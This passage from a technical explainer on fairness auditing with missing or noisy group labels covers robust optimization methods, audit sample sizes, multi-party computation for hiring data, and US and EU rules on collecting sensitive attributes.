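*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where a developer has a group label for everyone but knows that some labels are wrong, as some would be after imputation. The paper first analyzes what happens if the developer ignores the errors.

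Suppose a program labels 1,000 applicants as group A and 1,000 as group B, and 100 of each set of labels are wrong. A model approves 500 people with each label, so both groups appear to have a 50% approval rate. In the worst case, which is the pattern behind Bharti and colleagues' bound, the model approved all 100 members of group A who were labelled B and rejected all 100 members of group B who were labelled A. Group A's true approval rate is then 60% and group B's is 40%.

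Wang and colleagues prove a general limit on this damage. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions p and p̂, which is

TV(p, p̂) = ½ Σ |p(x) − p̂(x)|.

The total variation distance TV(p, p̂) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and p̂ give to any event. If p describes the real members of a group and p̂ describes the people with that label, the group's true approval rate differs from the apparent one by at most TV(p, p̂). If the program gets the group's size right, this distance is no larger than the share of the group's members whom it mislabels. In the example that share is 10%, and both true rates are exactly 10 points away from the apparent ones.

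The developer can apply this limit in training by requiring the fairness rule to hold, for each group, under every distribution within the given distance of the labelled one. If the error rate is correct, a model that meets this condition will also meet the rule for the real groups.

The condition can be very hard to meet. Suppose no group's approval rate may be more than 5 points below the overall rate. At least one labelled group is at or below the overall rate, and if 10% of labels are wrong, that group's true rate could be another 10 points lower. The lender can be certain of meeting the rule only by approving almost everybody or almost nobody. Bharti and colleagues found a similar limit when they adjusted models that were already trained.

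Wang and colleagues therefore added a second method, which builds on the audit by Kallus and colleagues and gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. The developer needs a small dataset with both the program's labels and the true ones to estimate how often people with each label belong to each group. In the example, 10% of the people labelled B belong to A. Since the model approved half of the people labelled B, the probability of being in group A can be anything from 0 to 20% among those approved, as long as it averages 10% across the approved and the rejected. This limits the adversary to the kinds of error that actually occur. The method helps most when most errors are in one direction, for example when survey respondents favour the more socially acceptable answer.

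At each step of training, a linear program finds the worst probabilities for the current model, and the software then adjusts the model. Wang and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this procedure gets as close as desired to the best model that meets the conditions. But the ideal version has to solve a very hard optimization problem at every step and produces a random mixture of models. Their experiments used a faster version without this guarantee.

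The tests of both robust methods used 48,842 US census records from 1994, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, and records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The groups were three racial categories in the first dataset and three levels of education in the second. Between 10% and 50% of the group labels were changed at random. Training that treated the changed labels as correct broke the fairness rule for the real groups, and the violations grew as the share of wrong labels rose. Both robust methods met the rule on average at every error level.

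The robust models made more prediction errors, and the difference grew with the share of wrong labels. The method based on total variation distance generally did worse than the one based on probabilities. Nearly all of the added error came from not knowing the correct labels. On the census data, the error rate was 14.5% without any fairness rule and 14.6% with the rule and the true groups.

There was also little unfairness to remove. The unconstrained census model broke the rule by only 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The robust methods gave more protection than this test needed, because they guard against label errors that are as closely connected with the model's decisions as possible, while the wrong labels here were random and had no connection with those decisions.

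### Recommendations for users of unknown gender

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the total variation bound to recommender systems in *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes*. They wanted the average predicted rating to be the same for men and women, but had gender data for only some users. They trained a program to predict the other users' gender from their past ratings, measured its error rate, and minimized the largest gap in average predicted ratings possible given that error rate.

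One test used about 940,000 film ratings from the website MovieLens, converted to 1 if above three stars and 0 otherwise. The table gives the gap between men's and women's average predicted ratings, in percentage points.

| Users of known gender | No fairness training | Known users only | Imputed genders | Worst case | All genders known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
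| 50% | 2.25 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Worst-case training did much better than imputation when most genders were missing, and slightly worse when 90% were known. Gender was harder to predict in video data from the Chinese company Tencent. With 10% of genders known in that data, the gap was 0.73 points with imputation, 0.68 with no fairness training, and 0.19 with worst-case training.

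At that level of missing data, the typical error in predicted ratings rose by 1.3% on MovieLens and 1.9% on the Tencent data. These increases are small partly because Shi and colleagues considered only settings that kept the error within about 2% of the best result on separate validation data. A developer who needed a guarantee couldn't set such a limit in advance.

Some users may not allow a company to infer their gender. For them, the method starts from a random label and sets the permitted distance to 1, the maximum, which rules nothing out. This respects their refusal but enlarges the set of possibilities the system has to guard against.

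### Using the labels and totals that exist

Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, started from data in which some people have reliable group labels and the rest have none. Their method, Worst-off DRO, keeps the known labels, requires each group's total to be close to a given share, and lets the adversary assign everyone else. It extends Group DRO, a common method that needs a label for everyone and keeps increasing the weight on groups with high average loss. The objective is

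min over θ, max over q, max over g of Σ q_j × (average loss of group j under g),

where the group weights q_j add up to 1.

The inner problem is a linear program. Suppose three people have losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and none of their group labels are known. Group 1 must contain 60% of them, or 1.8 people, and group 2 must contain the other 1.2. Training currently gives group 1 more weight relative to its size, so the program assigns the highest losses to group 1. It puts the first person and 0.8 of the second in group 1, and the remaining 0.2 of the second and all of the third in group 2. Group 1's average loss is then (0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 1.8 = 0.72, and group 2's is 0.17.

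If the true assignment is in the set, the worst group's loss under the adversary's assignment can't be lower than the worst real group's loss. Reducing the first therefore puts a lower ceiling on the second. To set the totals, the developer can estimate each group's share from the people with labels, as long as the other labels are missing completely at random. Lokhande and colleagues give a minimum probability that the set contains the true assignment:

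1 − 2e^(−2Nε²) − 2e^(−2Kδ²).

N is the number of people, K is the number with labels, and each group's share may differ from the estimate by up to δ + ε.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 images of birds on land or water backgrounds, 508 of them with group labels. With K = 508 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.16, so the formula can guarantee at most 84%. But an allowance of 5 points is about five times the smallest group's share of the labelled images, which is 5 out of 508. In their tests on this dataset, accuracy was similar for total allowances of up to 1 point and fell above that. At 1 point, the last term is greater than 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. The formula is conservative, so the true assignment may well have been in the set anyway, but a developer with 508 labels couldn't rely on that.

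The main experiments kept about 10% of the group labels. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the minority group.

| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Income | Celebrity photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60 | 13 | 68 | 45 |
| Group DRO, labelled examples only | 44 | 36 | 67 | 40 |
| Worst-off DRO | 65 | 39 | 71 | 49 |
| Group DRO, every label known | 83 | 50 | 82 | 80 |

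Worst-off DRO did better than the other methods that lacked full labels, and its overall accuracy stayed within 2 points of ordinary training. However, complete labels helped far more. On the celebrity photos, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the minority group was blond men, Worst-off DRO gained 4 points over ordinary training, while training with full labels gained 35. The missing labels were all removed completely at random, so the experiments don't show how the method performs when people have reasons for withholding them.

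### Protecting groups that nobody has named

A developer with no group labels can still let the adversary set how much each person counts. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues proposed this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) for services that retrain on their own users. If a model serves a minority group badly, some people in that group leave, the next round of training has fewer examples from them, and the service gets worse for those who stay. Ordinary training can make an initially fair model unfair in this way.

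The developer only has to choose the minimum size of the groups to protect. Suppose a model makes mistakes about 20 of 100 people. A group of 40 or more can contain at most those 20 mistakes, so its error rate can't exceed 50%, whoever its members are. More generally, if every group makes up at least a share α of the population, no group's average loss can exceed the average among the α share of people with the highest losses. Training to reduce that average lowers the upper limit for all such groups. Hashimoto and colleagues used a slightly different set of distributions, which also makes training concentrate on people whose loss is above a threshold. In a test of text autocompletion with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, their method made minority users more satisfied than ordinary training did and reduced the growth of the disparity over time.

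The people with the highest losses may not belong to any disadvantaged group. Some are simply hard to predict, and others have a wrong outcome on record. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid chasing such cases by limiting what the adversary can single out. In their method, a second model looks at each person's data and outcome and produces a score, fᵢ, between 0 and 1. The weight on person i is

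λᵢ = 1 + n × fᵢ ÷ Σ fⱼ,

where n is the number of people and the sum runs over all of them. With four people and scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets a weight of 4 and the others get 1.33 each. The second model learns to give high scores where losses are high, while the main model learns to reduce the weighted loss. The second model was linear in their experiments, so it could raise the weight on a broad type of person but not pick out scattered individuals.

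The performance measure is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one. The table gives the lowest AUC of any protected group.

| Method | Income | Law school admission | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' method | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

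Adversarial reweighting helped a little on two datasets and not on the third. Lahoti and colleagues suggest two reasons. A simple model could predict race with at least 90% accuracy on the first two datasets but only 61% on the reoffending data, so the adversary had less information to use. The recorded outcomes in that dataset are also known to contain errors, which probably hurt the older method most. In a separate test on the income data, they set α to 0.2 and replaced some outcomes with wrong ones. The two methods did about equally well until more than 20% of outcomes were wrong, and then the older method became much worse.

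Later methods try to discover the groups during training. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and Lyu, 2025) presents a method that sorts people into hidden groups while reducing the worst group's loss. The method improved worst-group performance on three real datasets, but it can find the groups only if the developer has attributes relevant to fairness.

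Training a model against the worst case does not measure the disparity between groups. If every group's error rate is at most 50%, the rates could be 50% and 0%, or 20% for everyone. A low loss in every group also doesn't imply similar approval rates. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, a lender that predicts repayment perfectly has no loss in either group, but its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. An auditor still needs group labels, or a range for the disparity based on a proxy, to judge such a model.

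### Guarding against a different population

A developer who knows everyone's group may still worry that next year's applicants will differ from this year's. The Wasserstein distance measures such a change by the least that people's data must move, on average, to turn one population into the other. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) compute the largest disparity among populations within a given distance of the audited sample.

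The adversary may change people's other data but not their group or true outcome, because changing either has an infinite cost. The method therefore assumes that the labels are complete and correct. It deals with distribution shift but not with missing labels.

In the simplest version, each person's data may move by at most δ, and only people close to the threshold for approval matter:

largest increase in disparity = share of group A rejected within δ of approval + share of group B approved within δ of rejection.

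Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $50,000, and an adversary can change each person's income by up to $1,000. If 4% of group A earn just under the threshold and 6% of group B earn just over it, the disparity (A's approval rate minus B's) could rise by 10 points. In another version, the adversary is limited only in the average change across everyone, so it starts with the people whose changed decisions add most to the disparity per dollar of income changed. Changing one person's decision shifts the approval rate of a small group more than that of a large one, so models are harder to certify when the minority is small.

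Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people each from data on home-equity credit applications and trained a model on each sample. The worst-case disparity calculated from a sample was usually higher than the disparity in the full dataset, as an upper limit should be. They designed the calculation for audits, but a developer could also use it as a constraint during training. To cover missing labels, the calculation would have to let the adversary change group labels, which could also change the group totals that the formulas treat as fixed.

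### A better-served worst group or a smaller gap

Lahoti and colleagues also tested MinDiff, a method that uses group labels to penalize differences between groups. It reduced the gap in false-positive rates between men and women to between 2 and 5 points on the three datasets. But on the income data, the worst-off group's AUC was 0.835, lower than with ordinary training (0.867) or adversarial reweighting (0.881).

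Retraining can also widen the gap between groups while lowering the error rate for each. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10% for group A and from 30% to 25% for group B, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, notes that focusing on the worst case doesn't guarantee better results on measures that compare groups.

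The right goal depends on the use. Lahoti and colleagues argue that in fields such as healthcare, it is often unreasonable to close a gap by making a model less accurate for the group it serves best. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. But an audit that compares a disparity with a tolerance could fail a model trained on that principle, even if no other model serves the worst-off group better.

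Worst-case training can also close a gap by making a model worse for everyone. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compares Group DRO with ordinary training for a model that scores comments for toxicity. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic. Group DRO removed the differences in calibration between comments about different identity groups by making the scores unreliable for all of them, with an average calibration error about ten times as high as with ordinary training. A simpler method that gave some examples more weight caused less overall miscalibration than Group DRO but roughly tripled the differences for comments about Black and white people. Group labels were available, so missing labels did not cause these problems.

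### Whether imputation does nearly as well

A developer could avoid the adversary by imputing the missing labels and using an ordinary fairness method. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) examines how accurate the labels have to be. It tests six methods on three datasets: 7,214 criminal defendants, 30,000 credit card clients and 736 politicians on Twitter. With labels about 75% accurate, all six methods gave fairer results on every dataset than no mitigation did, and the models' accuracy changed by no more than 2%.

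The politicians' data had the most bias. The task was to predict their party from their posts, and the fairness measure was the ratio between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, which should be at least 0.8 under the four-fifths rule. The ratio was 0.52 without mitigation, 0.73 with the best method using imputed genders, and 0.94 with the best method using true genders. Imputed genders gave about half the improvement that true genders did, but left the ratio below the threshold.

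These results weaken the argument for worst-case training when a developer only wants to improve a model, but they don't offer the guarantee that worst-case training is meant to provide. In the simulated tests, the chance of a wrong label could differ between groups, but within each group it was unrelated to the model's decisions.

Leaving group labels blank may be better than filling them in badly. *FairSplit* (2026) tests a fairness method on celebrity photos after deleting some group labels or switching them to the wrong group. With ordinary training, the groups' rates of positive predictions differed by 52.8 points.

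| Share of labels affected | Gap with labels deleted | Gap with labels switched |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |

The method kept most of its benefit when 30% of the labels were missing, but had no benefit when 30% were wrong. If a developer filled in the missing 30% and got a third of them wrong, 10% of all labels would be wrong and the gap would be about 28 points, the same as if the labels were left blank. In this test, imputation would therefore have to be right more than two thirds of the time to be worth doing. The deletions and errors were random, so the break-even point could be quite different when people choose whether to report their group.

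When very few group labels exist, the main danger of using only those is that they may be unrepresentative by chance. In *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes*, Shah, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained with less than 1% of the group labels in the census income data couldn't reach the fairness levels possible with all of them. They therefore drew many random subsamples of the known labels and required the model to be fair on each one. This brought fairness close to what full labels allowed while keeping predictions accurate. They also show, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the added requirement sometimes doesn't reduce accuracy. But every subsample comes from people who gave their group, so the method can't protect against systematic differences between them and everyone else.

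Methods that train without group labels may still need some to choose the final model. *ProME* (2026) describes a procedure that learns from images and outcomes alone, splitting the training data by how confidently a first model classifies each image. The developer then needs a separate validation set, with a group label for every example, to fit the network's last layer and decide which version to use.

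## Collecting the missing labels instead

It would often be better to ask people which group they belong to than to work without the labels by using a range, a restricted range or worst-case training. In Lokhande and colleagues' tests, having every label helped minority groups far more than worst-case training did. An audit needs labels for only a random sample of people, which is enough to estimate two approval rates.

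### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose the auditor draws applicants at random and learns the group of everyone drawn. If the sample contains n people from each group, the 95% margin of error for the disparity is

1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n],

where a and b are the groups' approval rates. When both rates are near 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.5/n). Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

n = 0.5 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 768.

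About 770 people from each group are therefore enough to estimate the disparity to within 5 points, whether the lender has 20,000 applicants or 20 million. For Northside and Southside, by contrast, the range stayed 119 points wide no matter how many applications the auditor had.

The sample works because the auditor decides by lottery whose labels to leave out, which makes them missing completely at random.

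The required sample grows quickly as the margin of error shrinks. A margin of 2.5 points takes about 3,070 people per group, and a margin of 1 point takes about 19,200. The total sample must also be larger when one group is small. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, the auditor has to draw about 8,100 people for a 5-point margin, about 405 of whom will belong to group B. Drawing more people from areas where group B is common reduces this total, as long as the auditor weights the answers to correct for the imbalance. A proxy used this way only helps find people, so a weak one does not bias the estimate.

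### When people decline to answer

The formula assumes that everyone in the sample gives their group. Suppose the auditor samples 2,000 applicants, half of whom the lender approved, and 400 decline to give their group. The lender approved 200 of those 400. The other 1,600 are split evenly between the groups, with approval rates of 52.5% for group A and 47.5% for group B.

If all 200 approved people who declined to give their group belong to group A, and all 200 rejected people who declined belong to group B, the approval rates are 620 of 1,000 and 380 of 1,000, a disparity of 24 points. The opposite assignment gives −16 points. Drawing 200,000 people would cut the sampling error from about 4 points to 0.4. But if a fifth of them declined in the same pattern, the possible disparity would still range from −16 to 24 points.

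With equal groups and equally many approvals and rejections among the decliners, the width of the range is twice the share who decline.

| Share who decline | Disparity range | Verdict at 10 points, ignoring sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 only | Pass |
| 2% | 2.9 to 6.9 | Pass |
| 5% | −0.3 to 9.8 | Pass |
| 10% | −5.5 to 14.5 | Undetermined |
| 20% | −16.0 to 24.0 | Undetermined |
| 40% | −37.0 to 43.0 | Undetermined |

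Few voluntary surveys reach a 95% response rate, so an auditor who collects labels will usually still have to either assume something about the people who declined or report a range.

### Computing a disparity without seeing the labels

Some people decline to state their group because they don't want an employer or lender to know it. Multi-party computation (MPC) may reassure them. This family of cryptographic methods lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses MPC to measure pay gaps by sex and race.

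A simple version splits each label into two numbers. Let the label be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. A computer draws a random number for each person, adds it to the label and gives the sum to the employer. An independent third party gets the negative of the random number. Here are three approved applicants:

| Applicant | Label | Random number | Employer's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
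| First | 1 | 52 | 53 | −52 |
| Second | 0 | 17 | 17 | −17 |
| Third | 1 | 88 | 89 | −88 |
| Total | 2 | | 159 | −157 |

Each party adds up its own shares and reveals only the total. Since 159 − 157 = 2, two of the three applicants belong to group B, but neither party can tell which two. Repeating this for rejected applicants gives the remaining numbers for the disparity formula. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, like the hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the label.

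### A protocol for monitoring hiring

In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for employers in the European Union. After candidates learn the result of their application, a third party such as a research centre asks which group they belong to. The third party splits each answer into two shares, sends one to the employer and deletes the original. If a candidate declines, it splits a dummy value instead, so the employer can't see who answered. The joint computation skips the dummies and releases only group-level results.

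Staff of the Spanish job site InfoJobs, who were part of the team, tried the system on 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024. The whole process took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. A data scientist, with help from colleagues, spent roughly five months on development, mostly joining the company's databases, calculating results in advance and designing a dashboard. In a separate test on simulated candidates, the protocol's results matched those of an ordinary calculation almost exactly.

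The trial shows that the computation is practical to run, but it didn't test whether candidates would disclose their ethnicity. InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only ages and genders that candidates had already given.

The privacy guarantee also requires that the employer and the third party follow the protocol and never pool their shares, which together reveal every label. The third party briefly sees each label before splitting it, so candidates have to trust it to delete the original. Splitting the label on the candidate's device would avoid this. A correct result can still reveal someone's group. If an employer hired only one person, for example, the number of group B members among those hired shows which group that person belongs to.

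MPC can't recover the labels of people who decline to share them. He, Baranowska and colleagues think a candidate's decision to donate data is almost certainly related to something else about them, and quite likely depends on their group. Asking after the hiring decision takes pressure off candidates, but rejected candidates may then respond differently from successful ones, a question the team leaves open.

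When donation depends on the group, the team suggests, among other options, a worst-case interval, but warns that it may be "too wide to support actionable decisions". The protocol could calculate one with little extra work, because it would only have to release the numbers of successful and unsuccessful candidates who gave no label, in addition to the usual totals.

### What the law lets companies collect, and what they must test

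US rules on asking for race and sex depend on the type of loan. Unless a law requires it, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator. This rule leaves car lenders without labels. But it has an exception for self-tests, in which lenders check their own compliance, so a car lender that wants labels for an audit may be able to collect them legally.

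Mortgage lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally have to collect data on race, ethnicity and sex, as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* explains. A separate law requires lenders to collect data on small-business loans, including the owners' race and sex. The CFPB narrowed its rule for small-business loan data in 2026 and set a compliance date of January 1, 2028.

These duties to collect remain, but the legal pressure to test has weakened. Under the disparate impact standard in the CFPB's Regulation B, a lending practice could be illegal if it had a discriminatory effect and no legitimate business justification, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The risk of liability gave lenders a reason to audit their models, although Regulation B did not require them to.

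The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in effect since July 21, ended disparate-impact liability under the regulation. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the agency reasoned that a ban on discriminating "on the basis of" race does not refer to an action's effects. In August, Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

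The change may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued on October 29 to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. It was the second such suit. For now, mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but the CFPB no longer treats an unintentional disparity in those records as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

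In the EU, companies were allowed to use group labels before most of them were required to test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This prohibition doesn't cover sex and age, which made the InfoJobs trial easier.

The EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, replaced this exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers, the companies that use AI systems, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk. Providers and deployers may process sensitive data for this purpose only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised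 data, would not be enough. They must secure the data, keep other parties from accessing it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Another part of the Act does require providers of high-risk systems to do so. That requirement takes effect on December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, after a delay described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

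It is less clear how Article 4a applies to a system already in use. He, Baranowska and colleagues, writing before its adoption, describe the exception as limited to data for training, validating and testing models. The final wording for deployers contains no such limit, so an employer may be able to use it to monitor live decisions. The ban on access by other parties could still complicate an outside audit. The hiring protocol relies on consent instead. An employer can't easily obtain valid consent because candidates may fear that refusing will hurt their chances. An independent body that asks after the decision has a stronger case that consent is valid.

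The disparity range could also help show whether a company meets the requirement of strict necessity. If a range calculated without sensitive data already supports a pass or a fail, the company will find it hard to argue that it needs the labels. If the range supports neither, it helps the company document why other data were not enough, as Article 4a requires.

### Objections to collecting labels

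The law treats group labels as sensitive because companies can misuse them. A lender that knows applicants' race can discriminate directly, and a leak can expose people to harm from others. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that the use of sensitive data for bias detection be narrowly defined and limited to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported.

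Sampling partly answers this objection, since an auditor who needs 1,540 labels has no reason to store two million. Splitting and deleting the labels reduces the risk further. But once the labels are deleted, nobody can recheck a disputed result, and the auditor has to ask people again for next year's audit.

Mistrust is harder to fix with technology. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe and analysed 795 responses. Participants rated how acceptable they found different ways of collecting and protecting their data, on a scale converted to 0–100.

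| Choice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Anonymised and encrypted data | 76 |
| The same, with data split between parties | 86 |
| Storage by a research centre | 77 |
| Storage by a specialised company | 57 |
| No payment | 40 |
| $5 gift card | 80 |

Non-white participants rated basic protection (anonymisation and encryption) at 80, against 74 for white participants, which is encouraging because one might expect minorities to be the most reluctant to share. But the participants came from a paid survey platform and answered questions about hypothetical schemes, so actual refusals could be much more common. Payment seems to help, but the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a large payment could put pressure on people who need the money.

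Another objection is that the categories may fit people badly. The survey's sample included extra non-white participants, and about 8% of all participants reported a mixed ethnic background. If an auditor with two categories treated each of those people as possibly belonging to either, the range would be about 16 points wide under the conditions of the earlier table, the same as if 8% had declined to answer. It would be better to let people tick several boxes, apply the same counting rule to everyone who ticks more than one, and publish the disparity under each reasonable rule.

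Broad categories can also hide a disparity. The InfoJobs trial put everyone over 37 in one age group, so a tool that rejected nearly all applicants over 60 might show only a small gap between age groups. Finer categories would reveal the disparity, but each one needs enough people for a reliable estimate.

### Which labels to collect first

An auditor with a limited budget should start with the people whose labels could change the disparity most. Suppose a hiring tool selects 100 of 1,000 applicants. The auditor has labels for 400 people in each of two groups, and the tool selected 40 from each. The other 200 people have no labels, and the tool selected 20 of them. The auditor can afford to collect 20 more labels, and the people asked turn out to be split evenly between the groups.

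| New labels | Disparity range |
|---|---|
| None | −7.4 to 7.4 |
| 20 rejected applicants | −6.9 to 6.9 |
| 20 selected applicants | −3.7 to 3.7 |

Collecting labels for the selected applicants halves the range. At a 10% selection rate, moving one selected person from one group to the other changes the disparity about nine times as much as moving one rejected person. If the tool selected 90% of applicants, the labels of rejected applicants would matter most. When the auditor has a proxy such as neighbourhood, the best place to start collecting labels is where both groups and both decisions are common, as in Southside.

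In a random sample, the most useful labels to collect are usually those of the people who declined. The auditor could randomly pick 100 of the 400 decliners in the sample of 2,000 and try them again by phone or through an organization they trust. If all 100 answered, each could represent four decliners, and only sampling error would remain. If 80 answered, the unresolved share would fall from 20% of the sample to 4%, and the range would shrink from 40 points to about 8. Inviting another 2,000 people would leave the range at 40 points if the pattern of refusals were the same.

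## Whether labels are missing by accident or by design

Following up with people who declined to give their group is worth the expense if they differ from those who answered. Researchers disagree about how large this difference is likely to be, and the choice between a point estimate and a range depends heavily on it.

On one view, labels go missing for mundane reasons. A form has no suitable box, a receptionist is busy, or a candidate skips the question. Nobody arranges these gaps to hide a disparity, so an auditor who assumes the worst arrangement is guarding against manipulation that isn't happening. On this view, the auditor can get a good point estimate from the labelled people, perhaps after reweighting, and reporting a range from −16 to 24 points only obscures it.

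On the other view, a company that keeps its own records can benefit from gaps in them, and people may decline to state their group because of how the company treated them. An estimate from the labelled people could then be wrong by an unknown amount, so the auditor should report a range.

### Why the decision matters as well as the group

As with the 100 applicants, the estimate can be right even when one group withholds its labels far more often than the other, provided that the decision doesn't affect who answers. If it does, the size of the error can be calculated from a group's odds, the number approved divided by the number rejected. Within each group,

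odds among labelled people = true odds × (label rate among approved ÷ label rate among rejected).

Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 55% of group B, a disparity of 5 percentage points. In group A, 80% of people give their label whether or not the lender approved them.

In group B, 60% of approved members and 80% of rejected members answer, perhaps because rejected applicants want someone to examine their treatment. Of every 100 members, 33 approved and 36 rejected members answer. The approval rate among those who answer is 47.8%, so the estimated disparity is 12.2 points. With a tolerance of 10 points, the model fails an audit that it should pass, even though nobody planned which labels would be missing.

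To justify a worst-case assumption, the auditor therefore needs evidence about how the decision affects who answers the group question, as well as evidence that one group leaves it blank more often.

### What health records show

Some of the best evidence comes from health care, where researchers can sometimes recover the missing labels. According to *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*, 14.91% of emergency records from Britain's National Health Service had no known ethnicity. Ethnicity was more often unknown for younger patients, people who needed only low-level care, and people who made few or short visits.

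When group labels are missing more often for patients who rarely visit, the cause looks accidental, since staff have fewer chances to ask them. But the missing labels could still distort a comparison between groups. Patients who rarely visit also tend to have fewer recorded diagnoses, so missing labels are related to an outcome that a researcher may want to compare.

*Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of missing and mismatched labels. The study linked the primary care records of 5.86 million US patients to the race and ethnicity their households had reported to the Census Bureau. The clinics had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of the patients, and their label disagreed with the census for another 8.0%. These problems changed the estimated differences between groups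 for all 50 health outcomes studied. The effects were largest for small groups. For example, the rate of type 2 diabetes diagnoses among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients changed by 24%.

Leaving out people without labels can also make a disparity look too small. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* cites a study of coronavirus infections in which accounting for missing race data increased the estimated differences between white people and most minority groups.

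These studies support a position between the two views. Missing labels can bias a comparison even when nobody chose which ones to omit, so treating them as missing at random is risky. But accidental gaps give no reason to expect the most extreme assignment of group labels.

### What experiments with deleted data show

In three datasets, Bhatti and colleagues deleted half of the values of variables such as credit history and capital gains. In one version, the chance of deletion depended only on a person's group. They then filled the gaps or dropped the incomplete records, trained models, and tested them on complete data. The kind of missingness made no significant difference to fairness, which might seem to support the first view.

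Their detailed results are less reassuring, because the kind of missingness had a statistically significant effect in 4 of 18 fairness tests. In three of those, the effect depended on how they handled the gaps. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) had already shown theoretically that filling in missing values with averages can be less accurate for one group when the groups' missing rates differ, even if values are missing at random within each group. But both papers deal with missing information about applicants, not missing group labels.

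Tomar deleted group labels in two ways. In the first, everyone was equally likely to lose their label. In the second, people outside the largest combination of race and sex were only a quarter as likely to keep theirs. When the target was to keep 50% of labels, the audit's recommended method changed in 29.5% of comparisons in the first version and 36.5% in the second. When the target was 10%, it changed in 42.2% and 44.6%. Group-dependent deletion therefore changed the recommendation more often, though still less often than rerunning the audit did. These figures don't show how much the measured disparity changed.

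### Learning how often each group withholds its label

If the chance that a label is missing depends on the group in a simple way, software may be able to learn the pattern. *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) estimates a separate withholding rate for each group while predicting the missing labels.

It isn't obvious that each group's withholding rate can be estimated, because the auditor doesn't know which group the people who didn't answer belong to. Of the 100 applicants in the first example, 40 said they belonged to group A, 40 said group B, and 20 didn't answer. Those 20 could be split evenly between the groups, in which case a fifth of each group withheld their labels. They could also all belong to group B, in which case a third of that group withheld their labels and nobody in group A did.

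Other information about the applicants can settle the question, as a simplified calculation shows. Let w_A and w_B be the groups' withholding rates. Among people of any one type, such as residents of one neighbourhood, let r_A and r_B be the shares who report each group. If withholding depends only on the group, then

r_A ÷ (1 − w_A) + r_B ÷ (1 − w_B) = 1,

because the two terms are the groups' true shares. Suppose 72% of people in one neighbourhood report group A and 6% report group B, while in another the figures are 24% and 42%. The two equations have one solution, in which 20% of group A and 40% of group B withhold their labels. Group A's true shares are 90% and 30%.

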